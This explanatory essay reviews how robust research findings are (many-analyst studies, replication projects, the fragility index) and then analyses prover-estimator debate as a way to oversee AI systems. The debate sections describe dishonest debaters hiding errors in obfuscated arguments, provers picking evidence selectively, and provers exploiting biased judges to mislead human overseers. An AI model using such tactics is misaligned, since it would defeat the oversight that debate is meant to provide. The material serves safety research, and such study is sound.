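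Specification-curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed, adds a standard graph and a test. The analyst sorts the 48 estimates from lowest to highest, plots them as a curve and marks under each one the options that produced it. The analyst also tests whether the whole set of results is stronger than chance would produce. If the course had no effect, about 2.4 of the 48 analyses would be significant on average. But the analyses all use data from the same people, so a fluke that makes one significant tends to make many others significant too.

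If a lottery decided who took the course, the analyst can randomly shuffle the labels "took the course" and "did not", which removes any real effect, and rerun all 48 analyses after each shuffle. Suppose that 30 analyses were significant with the real labels, and that only 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce at least 30. The probability of getting that many significant results by chance is then about 1.2%.

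Both methods cover only the options that one team thinks of. A many-analyst study instead gives the same data and question to many teams and lets each choose its own analysis.

### Many teams, one dataset

The first of these studies, published in 2018 by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, had 29 teams examine whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31.

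The teams may not all have answered the same question. One could ask whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether they get more than light-skinned players in the same position and league. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later many-analyst study in epidemiology, sociologists who reanalysed the football project found four interpretations of its question and attributed the variation in results to them. Other researchers found that results varied less among teams whose analyses their peers trusted more.

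In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a similar study of brain imaging. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how 70 teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions and tested nine hypotheses. Each hypothesis concerned whether a certain brain region responded to a certain feature of the task. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

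For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams answered yes. For each of three others, 6% did, and for each of the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. Some teams with very similar maps of brain activity gave different answers, because the answer also depends on the team's significance threshold and how it draws the boundaries of a brain region.

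For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used a survey covering 31 countries. The organisers promised every team co-authorship whatever it found, and each team submitted its plan before running its models.

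Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. About 25% were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration. Of the 89 verdicts, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not predict their results. Breznau and colleagues tried to explain the estimates using the teams' 107 most common decisions, but 95% of the variation remained unexplained.

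They called this variation massive. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) disagreed in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, because 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. In that range, a one-unit increase in immigration went with a change in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation in either direction. With tens of thousands of respondents, even effects this small can be statistically significant. Mathur and colleagues added that if much of the remaining variation is ordinary statistical error, it is not surprising that the teams' decisions failed to explain it.

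Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. They had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, and immigration could affect support for pensions but not for unemployment benefits. He added that the best-known earlier study of the question had mostly found no effect, so the project could count as a successful replication. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not set out to replicate a finding or identify the best test.

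The critics are right about the estimates, since nearly all the teams found an effect close to zero. But the teams' verdicts differed, and someone who read only one team's paper could have reached any of the three conclusions.

In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) had 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists analyse two unpublished datasets, the most teams in any of these studies. One dataset was used to test whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings. The average of the 141 usable estimates clearly showed that they do, but individual estimates ranged from a large effect to none, and a few were significant in the opposite direction.

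The other dataset concerned grass cover and the number of *Eucalyptus* seedlings. The 85 usable estimates averaged close to zero, and about a third were statistically significant in one direction or the other. As far as Gould and colleagues could tell, poor work did not cause this variation, because analyses far from the average did not receive worse peer reviews.

### A hundred published claims

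The organisers of many-analyst studies may have picked questions on which analysts were likely to disagree. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) tried to avoid this by drawing 100 studies from a stratified random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018. The sample came from SCORE, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to assess the credibility of published research. They chose one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

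How often findings survive depends on whether survival means getting the same estimate or reaching the same conclusion. Aczel and colleagues measured estimates in Cohen's d, which, when two groups are compared, is the difference between their averages in standard deviations.

| What had to match the original | Share of reanalyses that matched | Share of studies in which every reanalysis matched |
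|---|---|---|
| Estimate, to within 0.05 | 34% | 5% |
| Estimate, to within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Conclusion | 74% | 34% |

Of the reanalyses that reached a different conclusion, most found no effect or were inconclusive.

The stricter standard for estimates, the 0.05 band, is very narrow. In an experiment with 100 people in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.14, so a reanalysis could fall outside the band and still differ from the original estimate by much less than one standard error. But the estimates also shifted downward overall, from an average of 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, the new analysts may have favoured small ones, or both.

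Disagreement was also concentrated in certain claims. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of reaching the original conclusion, all five would do so in about 22% of studies (0.74^5), but they did so in 34%.

The sample is better than a hand-picked set of controversies, but it is not fully representative. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not obtain and studies whose published result nobody could reproduce with the original method. Both exclusions probably make the figures look better than they would for the whole literature. The analysts also saw the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the published approach, though some may have wanted to find something new.

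### New data

Another part of SCORE kept the method as close as possible to the original and changed the data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, using newly collected data or existing data that the original researchers had not used. The replications found a significant result in the same direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper is counted once. Small samples cannot explain most of the failures, because a typical replication had a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

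Effect sizes held up less well. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers had selected only positive results, which include chance overestimates.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Thirteen measures gave rates between 29% and 75%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original estimate lay within the replication's margin of error. The highest came from pooling the old and new data and checking whether the combined result was significant, which is a lenient test because it counts the original evidence again.

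Aczel and colleagues suggest combining replications with reanalyses, because a replication can reproduce a result that appears only under the original analysis. If an effect consistently appears with one analysis but not another across studies, the choice of analysis matters, and researchers need to understand why. If the analysis that produces the effect varies at random from study to study, the original result may have been noise.

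### Removing a few patients or households

A third kind of test keeps the question and the analysis but removes or alters a few observations. In medicine, the best-known version is the fragility index, which Michael Walsh and colleagues proposed in 2014 for trials that count events such as heart attacks. It is the smallest number of patients in the group with fewer events whose outcomes would have to change from no event to an event for the result to stop being statistically significant.

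Suppose a trial gives 200 patients a drug and 200 a placebo. Three patients on the drug have a heart attack, compared with 13 on the placebo. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is 1.9%. One more heart attack in the drug group would raise it to 4.4%. Two more would raise it to 8.9%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance, so the fragility index is 2.

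Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials with significant results from leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53% of the trials, the index was smaller than the number of patients whose outcomes were unknown because the researchers had lost contact with them.

A treatment can work even if its trial has a low index. In the example, five heart attacks against 13 would still favour the drug. Researchers also try to enrol only as many patients as they need to detect an effect, so many good trials end up near the threshold. The index is most useful when compared with the number of missing patients, as Walsh and colleagues did.

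For other kinds of analysis, it is harder to find the observations that matter most. Checking every way of removing four observations from 400 would take more than a billion analyses, or over 33 years at one second each. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found a shortcut:

1. Give every observation a weight of 1, and calculate how quickly the result would change if its weight fell slightly. This is the observation's influence.
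2. Rank the observations by how far removing each one would push the result towards the opposite conclusion.
3. Go down the list, adding up the predicted changes, until the total is large enough to overturn the conclusion.
4. Remove those observations and run the original analysis again.

The ranking is approximate because it assumes that the effects of removing observations add up, which works best when few are removed. But if the conclusion changes in the last step, this proves that a set of this size can overturn it, though a smaller set might too. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same procedure to studies of gene activity, in which each observation is a cell.

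Broderick and colleagues tested how many observations they had to remove from several well-known economic studies to change their findings. One study examined a 2008 lottery in Oregon that gave some low-income adults the chance to enrol in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. In Mexico, one study examined access to small loans and another examined Progresa, which made cash payments to poor families. The table shows the number of observations removed for each study.

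| Finding | Estimate (standard error) | Removed to lose significance | Removed to reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid: share of people not in poor health | 0.099 (0.018) | 100 (0.43%) | 155 (0.66%) |
| Medicaid: days per month of unimpaired activity | 1.32 (0.56) | 10 (0.05%) | 73 (0.33%) |
| Small loans in Mexico: business profit | −4.5 (5.9) | not significant | 1 (0.01%) |
| Progresa: consumption of poor families | 33.9 (4.5) | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
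| Progresa: consumption of their better-off neighbours | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |

In the loan study, one household out of 16,561 determined whether the estimated effect on profit was negative or positive. The estimate was smaller than its standard error, so its sign was already unreliable. The first Medicaid result is more surprising because it is more than five standard errors from zero, yet removing 0.66% of the people reverses it.

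Removing a small fraction of the data can reverse the sign of a finding even when the sample is large. Suppose a million measurements follow a bell curve with an average of 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors above zero. Removing the highest 1% of the measurements lowers the average by about 0.027, which makes it negative. More data would reduce the standard error but would not change this calculation, because it depends on the size of the effect relative to how much individual observations vary.

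Removing extreme values does not necessarily make a result stable. In the Progresa study, the original researchers had already removed the highest consumption figures among the better-off neighbours, but the result for this group was still much less stable than the one for poor families.

These figures describe the worst case, since removing 1% of the observations at random would hardly change any of the averages. They matter if the missing people differ systematically from the rest, or if policymakers want to apply the result to a slightly different population. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution about applying sensitive results elsewhere, but not discarding them.

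### What agreement among analysts can support

Teams that analyse the same dataset do not provide independent evidence about the world, because they share any flaws in the data, such as a question that survey respondents misunderstood or a sample that left out an important group. If half the variance of each team's error came from the shared data, 70 teams would be equivalent to just under two independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of sources. Their agreement would show that the conclusion does not depend on how they analysed those data, but it would be little evidence that other data would support it.

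Disagreement is easier to interpret if the teams were answering the same question, because it shows that at least some of their choices matter. Teams answering different questions may all be right. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that avoidable pitfalls have contributed to the variation in results, so a typical many-analyst study may overstate how much would remain if analysts agreed in advance on what to estimate. Aczel and colleagues think vague hypotheses are a plausible cause of the variation they found, but their study could not test this. More precise questions would not help readers of the existing literature, in which many claims are vague.

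### Which findings were stable

The direction of an effect was much more stable than its size. Only 2% of the reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues pointed the opposite way from the original, and for 9% of the claims in the replication project, the result was significant in the opposite direction.

All the analysts confirmed the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments that Aczel and colleagues examined, but in less than a third of the observational studies. Experimenters control how they collect their data and usually measure fewer variables, which probably leaves analysts with fewer choices. This comparison was exploratory, and the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

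Neither larger samples nor analysts with more self-reported expertise made a clear difference to how well findings held up. Findings did withstand the removal of data better when the effect was large compared with the variation between individuals, as it was for the poor families in Progresa.

Findings of no effect can be stable or fragile depending on how researchers state them. Broderick and colleagues show that in a large enough sample, researchers can always make a non-significant result significant by removing a small, fixed share of the data. A claim that the effect is smaller than some stated amount can survive the same removal. In the example with a million measurements, removing the highest 1% reversed the sign of the average, but the average stayed within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

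## The stability condition in prover-estimator debate, 2018–2026

If removing one household out of 16,561 can reverse a finding, the finding is a poor basis for policy. Arguments can be fragile in the same way. This is a problem for a proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other, because an honest debater can lose if the case depends on many small steps. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, and compares this requirement to a leave-one-out test of a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies).

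### Debate and obfuscated arguments

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed debate for tasks too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The person has to check only the points that the debaters dispute, not the whole answer. The method works if defending the truth is easier than defending a lie.

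The proposal had a basis in complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve problems. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE with work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. There was much less practical evidence. The only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits, and debate in ordinary language was still only a proposal.

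The theory also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which an honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many. But the honest debater may still have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short. In recursive debate, the debaters therefore repeatedly split the problem into subproblems and follow only one path down to something a person can judge.

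In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several problems, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Their standard example involves prime numbers. Suppose N is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that N is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that this is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater has to pick one, and the dishonest debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds,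 an honest debater who guesses has a one in a million chance of having picked the false claim every time.

A judge could reject every argument in which an error would be this hard to find. That would stop the dishonest debater, but the judge would also reject true conclusions that need long arguments.

### How prover-estimator debate works

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a debate in which the critic does not have to find the error. One system, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the defence is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

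1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. A consistency check compares the estimator's probability for the claim with the probability that its new estimates imply. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the difference and loses if it predicted the wrong one.
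5. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and this verdict replaces the consistency check.

Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 40%, then gives each subclaim 90% and treats them as independent. Those estimates imply 97% for the claim. A prover who said 40% was too low gains the difference, 57 percentage points, multiplied by the value of the round. One who said it was too high loses the same amount, and one who said it was about right gets nothing. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

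Later rounds are worth much more than earlier ones. In the 2025 version, each round is worth 80 times the one before if the argument must withstand errors of up to 10 points in the estimates. The prover also receives a very small initial reward, which is larger on average the more closely its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

### Why lying does not pay

In the prime number example, the estimator can give consistent estimates even though it cannot find the false claim. It can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. Because its estimates can depend on earlier answers, it can also treat exactly one of the ten claims as false, which implies a probability of zero that N is prime.

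The prover does not know where the factor is either, so nine times out of ten it picks a range without one. If it says that 90% is too low and a later round reveals the truth, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing. It also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high.

The 2025 paper proves a similar result in general. For every prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, whose probabilities the prover cannot tell from the truth. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns every answer the same probability. The construction then repeats two steps, finding a test the prover could run to tell the estimates from the truth and adjusting the estimates to remove the difference. The number of repetitions is limited, so the final estimator does not become too large.

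Nobody could run this procedure, because each step needs the true answers. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one. The computation in the proof also includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about a trillion for twenty. It does not grow with the length of the question, so theorists can treat it as a constant, but it could easily be too large in practice.

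The result also assumes that the two debaters know similar things. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator did not. Irving answered that the theory gives both systems the same heuristics, and that he would expect a stronger or very different prover to make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

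Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as people who find claims with a negative tone improbable. A prover could word and select subclaims to exploit this. Irving agreed this was a big issue. He described debate as a fast way to carry out a huge evaluation that people could in principle do in full, so if people are biased, even the full evaluation may be unsafe.

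### Why an honest prover needs stability

Suppose the prover is honest and defends a true claim with an argument of 100 steps, all correct and necessary. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 37% and each step 99%. Because 0.99^100 is about 0.37, the estimates are consistent, and the prover gains nothing from checking them. Whichever step the prover chooses next, the estimate is only one percentage point too low. The estimator can then give accurate estimates from that point on and be penalized for an error of only one point, although its estimate for the main claim was 63 points too low.

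Making later rounds even more valuable could restore the penalty, but each round would have to be worth over 100 times the one before. As the value rises more steeply, the first rewards become smaller compared with the last, and training needs more debates to distinguish an honest prover from a dishonest one. With enough subclaims, training would take about as long as checking the entire argument.

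When an argument is stable, an estimator that lies in this way faces a large penalty. In the three-subclaim example, an estimator that assigns the true claim a 40% probability has to lower each subclaim to about 43% to stay consistent. If all three subclaims are true, each estimate is 57 points too low. Whichever one the prover chooses, the large error carries into a round that counts 80 times as much. Eventually, either the estimator tells the truth, or a person judges the last claim and the prover receives the reward.

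An honest prover may lose some of the earlier rounds. For example, if the estimator says 40% and then gives estimates that imply only 20%, a prover who said "too low" loses 20 points. But all the earlier rounds together are worth at most about 1.3% of the current one, and when the estimator is caught, the prover's expected gain is at least 5% of the value of that round.

The proof that lying does not benefit the prover does not use stability, because it does not depend on how the prover splits up the claim. A fragile argument does not help a prover predict the direction of the estimator's errors. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that stability is required for usefulness but not for safety. If a true answer has no stable argument, an honest prover may receive too little reward for training to favour honesty. The people running the training should then be able to tell from the prover's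 low average reward that it has not worked.

Honest provers must also know the right answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be compact enough to debate. Irving explained in the discussion that without the first requirement, one could use algebra to rewrite a problem so that it always had plenty of independent evidence.

The main theorem of the 2025 paper combines these conditions. If n is the length of the question and ε the size of the errors that the argument can withstand, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least (1 − ε)/n on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. The estimator can hold any prover's average payoff down to about

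(share of answers that are correct)/n.

With ε at 1%, a prover who is always honest and has stable arguments gets about 0.99/n, and one who is right 70% of the time gets at most about 0.70/n. The paper derives from this that the prover answers wrongly less than 4ε of the time, or 4% here, if training converges to an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can.

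These guarantees hold on average, so the better-scoring side in any one debate may still be wrong. The differences in payoff are also very small. If ε is 10% and the debaters split a claim three times (d = 3), n is 80^4, or about 41 million, while a prover can win or lose up to 1 in the last round.

### The 2025 definition and votes among pieces of evidence

The 2025 paper defined stability with conditional probabilities. Let p_i be the correct probability of subclaim i, given the answers to the earlier subclaims, and let p′_i be another estimate of it. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if

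|P(claim true, using p) − P(claim true, using p′)| < ρε

whenever p_i and p′_i differ by less than ε for every subclaim and every possible set of earlier answers. The main theorem sets ρ to one half. Errors must therefore shrink by at least half on the way from the subclaims to the claim.

Few natural arguments meet the stability condition. With ε at 10%, the probability of the main claim must change by less than 5 points. A chain of five true steps fails, since lowering the probability of each step to 90% lowers that of the conclusion to 59%. In the discussion of the protocol, Beth Barnes called the definition pretty strong, because it rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the human debates where she first met the problem had used the wrong tactics, and could have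 built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

The 2025 paper uses independent evidence in this way. It calls a problem s-supported if every claim a person would have to judge has s pieces of evidence, each of which is right with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), whatever the other pieces show. This demanding threshold was chosen for convenience. Pieces that are right two-thirds of the time would also work if there were more of them.

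The method comes from John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build reliable circuits from unreliable components by replacing each component with several copies and letting the majority decide. In a debate, a vote among several pieces of evidence replaces each judged claim. At the next level up, several copies of each subclaim vote, and each copy needs its own new evidence. With k votes at each of d levels, every judged claim needs k^d independent pieces of evidence. Five votes at each of three levels would require 125.

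The proof itself requires more evidence. If the argument must withstand errors of 1% and each claim combines 800 votes, the proof's formula gives 13 inputs per vote, so a depth of three takes 2,197 pieces of evidence per judged claim. The human judge would see very few of them because the debate follows a single path, but the evidence would still have to exist, and the prover would have to know what it shows.

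The paper also warned that nobody can confirm s-supportedness by asking the judge more questions about the evidence. Confirming it requires knowing how the pieces of evidence came about, as with the dates of the magnetic reversals.

The protocol is safe without stability, but rewriting an argument as a series of votes to make it stable is safe only if the evidence is independent. After the rewrite, the debate is about the result of the votes. If five pieces of evidence share an error, the votes can give the wrong answer to the original question, and even an honest prover would defend that answer.

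### Three pieces of evidence and the 2026 correction

A July 2026 revision of the paper, which added Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as authors, corrected the definition of stability. The new definition limits how much the main claim can change when the marginal probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. A subclaim's marginal probability is its probability without assuming anything about the other subclaims.

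A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that three pieces of evidence all support a true claim, and the majority decides. An estimator gives each piece a 10% chance of being wrong. The probability of a wrong majority depends on how it thinks the errors are related:

- If they are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).
- If all three pieces always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.
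- In the worst case, exactly two pieces fail at a time, and each of the three possible pairs fails 5% of the time. Each piece is still wrong only 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

The marginal probabilities are the same in all three cases, but the 2025 definition covered only the first case and others close to it. If the three pieces always fail together, the second has a 0% chance of being right once the first is wrong. The correct probability for the second piece is 100%, so this conditional estimate is off by 100 points, and the definition excluded any estimator with an error that large. The vote was stable under that definition because 2.8 points is less than the permitted 5.

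In the debate, however, the prover may not see that conditional estimate. The consistency check draws an answer for each subclaim at random from the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator states its later probabilities only for the answers drawn so far. Nine times out of ten, the answer drawn for the first subclaim is "right", and then no estimate the prover sees is more than 10 points off. The 2025 proof nevertheless relied on a definition that requires the estimates to be close after every possible series of answers.

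Larger votes make the contrast greater. The table continues the calculation, with each piece wrong 10% of the time.

| Pieces of evidence | Wrong majority if independent | If all fail together | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 25 | about 1 in 6 million | 10% | 19.2% |

In the worst case, adding more pieces makes a wrong majority more likely, but never more than twice as likely as an error in a single piece.

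The same reasoning shows that the 2025 theorem about votes cannot hold if marginal probabilities replace conditional ones. For any set of subclaims that would overturn the main claim if they were all false, an estimator can assign a 10% chance to all of them being false and a 90% chance to everything being true. Each marginal probability then moves by at most 10 points, and the main claim's probability also moves by 10. No vote or other arrangement of the evidence can reduce this to 5. A definition based on marginal probabilities must therefore either let the main claim move at least as far as the subclaims or restrict how the estimator may relate the subclaims to each other.

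Voting can also make a long chain of claims less reliable if errors are not independent. Suppose a conclusion needs five claims, each decided by a vote among three pieces of evidence. If all the errors are independent, the conclusion fails 13% of the time, compared with 41% if each claim has only one piece of evidence. In the worst case, it fails 75% of the time with voting and 50% without.

Under the marginal definition, a vote of three pieces of evidence multiplies errors in the marginal probabilities by at most 1.5, and a larger vote by less than 2, whether or not the evidence is independent. Independence instead affects how likely the vote is to be right. Even when the evidence is independent, the estimator need not treat it that way, so a prover may have to argue about how the errors are related as well as about each piece. Whether there are arguments on scientific questions that meet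 either definition is a separate question.

### A first training experiment

Even if stable arguments exist, training still has to produce debaters who can find and assess them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct.

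Guan and Hou started the prover and the estimator as copies of the same model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and used larger commercial models in place of the human judge. To reflect the stability requirement, they had the judge check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. Similar models are likely to make the same errors when checking the same claim, so the repeated checks are closer to replication than to independent evidence.

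The estimator was trained after every batch of debates to minimise its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts. An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch, with rewards for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, with at most a slight early gain over an untrained pair, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

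A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next was not directly related to the first. The estimator had access to the passage but gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory are structurally mismatched with what training teaches, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence is weak. All their models were small, and a prover that barely changes during training has not responded to any incentives, good or bad. The estimator also learned from the judge's verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the protocol its reward is the opposite of the prover's.

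They acknowledge most of these limits and say their results do not refute the theory. Their debates were too shallow for the deep, obfuscated arguments the protocol is meant to handle, and included no deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment also did not test whether stable arguments exist. Most of these questions probably have good arguments, since the evidence is in the passage, but the provers could not reliably break a claim into relevant parts.

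## Whether scientific questions supply stable arguments

An honest prover needs only one stable argument for each true answer. If chemists could defend a conclusion in ten ways and nine were long chains of delicate steps, the prover could use the tenth. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an argument about a fuzzy question is unreliable anyway if a tiny change in one probability can overturn it, so requiring stability may exclude little that a careful judge would accept. Scientists also deliberately seek redundancy, using leave-one-out tests and methods that can fail independently. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments could have done more of this.

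In the July 2026 revision of the paper, stability is a matter of degree. An argument's ρ is the largest factor by which it can multiply small errors in the marginal probabilities of its subclaims, and it can now be greater than 1. Suppose 20 of 30 trials of a drug found a benefit, and the claim is that most of the trials did. An estimator gives each of the 20 a 1% chance of having found no benefit after all. The expected number of such mistakes is 0.2, but the claim fails only if there are at least five. So the claim can fail at most 0.2/5, or 4%, of the time, however the mistakes are related. This is four times the 1% error in each subclaim, so ρ is 4.

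The revision guarantees an honest prover a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split the claim. The table assumes three splits, each with an equally stable argument.

| Argument | ρ | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 30 trials, all 30 favourable | 2 | 1/16 |
| Majority of 30 trials, 20 favourable | 4 | 1/256 |
| Majority of 30 trials, 16 favourable | 16 | 1/65,536 |
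| Chain of 100 necessary steps | 100 | 1/100,000,000 |

A divided literature therefore gives a much less stable argument than a united one. The revision allows fragile arguments, but the reward for making them honestly would be very weak and so hard to detect in training.

The stable argument in this example is about what the trials reported, not whether the drug works. In 2009, a prover could have argued very stably, and correctly, that studies linked high HDL cholesterol to less heart disease. Concluding from this that HDL protects the heart required a single further step, and the whole argument could fail at that step.

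### Unstable points

Such points are probably common. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), most computations in practice will contain at least one. For example, a debater may first have to spell out what the question means, and a mistake there can invalidate everything that follows. If the interpretation is right 90% of the time and a majority of five independent supports is right 99.1% of the time, the whole argument holds only 89% of the time. More supports could raise this to 90% at most. The teams that studied red cards in football had this problem, since they shared a dataset but interpreted the question in four ways.

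The 2025 theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows which parts of an argument are unstable. AISI calls this unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Its researchers expect accidental mistakes in those parts to do less harm than deliberate ones, which might allow a weaker stability condition, but nobody has yet turned this into a theorem.

The revised definition admits arguments in which errors accumulate, but they require the additional resources shown in the table, so Barnes's objection to the 2025 definition now concerns those resources. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she added that stability trades off against compactness, and that the debate should be judged by how quickly it produces evidence about which side is dishonest. A short, somewhat fragile argument may do better than a very stable one that needs thousands of pieces of evidence.

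She also thought it was easy to find things that an AI system might know but could not defend with a compact, stable argument. Her example was translation by a system that has learned a language without any translated texts. It may know what a phrase means only from the combined evidence of a vast number of sentences, none of which establishes the meaning by itself. She acknowledged that such cases may be rare.

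Jacob Pfau, another participant, proposed testing debate on "proof advice". The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses a certain other theorem. The judge doesn't see the proof. A dishonest debater can describe a correct but different proof, so checking the mathematics does not settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally give, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like. He meant these questions as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. An experienced scientist may give good advice without being able to say where it came from.

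The famous examples of convergence are also a biased sample. Historians remember Perrin's thirteen values because they agreed. In 1836, when Dumas wanted to erase the word "atom" from science, neither side had a stable argument about whether atoms exist, although the answer was the same as it is now. Debate would be most useful on questions that are as unsettled today as that one was then. The record for ordinary published findings is mixed: among the studies that Aczel and colleagues sampled, only about a third had every reanalysis reach the original conclusion.

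### The prover chooses the evidence

In prover-estimator debate, the prover alone decides how to split a claim into parts. The estimator can doubt those parts but cannot introduce counterarguments, a limitation that AISI lists as a problem for future protocols. Scientists also select which evidence to present, but their rivals can publish evidence that was left out.

Selection can make even independent evidence misleading. Suppose 20 independent lines of evidence bear on a false claim, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly supporting it. If a judge picked five at random, all five would support the claim once in 3,125 times (0.2^5). But a prover who can search all 20 has a 37% chance of finding at least five that support it. The judge then sees five sound methods with unrelated errors and no sign that the prover left out the other 15.

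An estimator that has learned how often such lists accompany false claims will give the claim a lower probability, so the prover cannot gain on average. But an honest prover then has to show that its list is complete as well as correct. Casertano and colleagues dealt with selection by voting on their methods before calculating the Hubble constant. A debate could similarly require the prover to name its lines of evidence before looking at the results, but this is hard to enforce when the results are already published.

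### A shared blind spot

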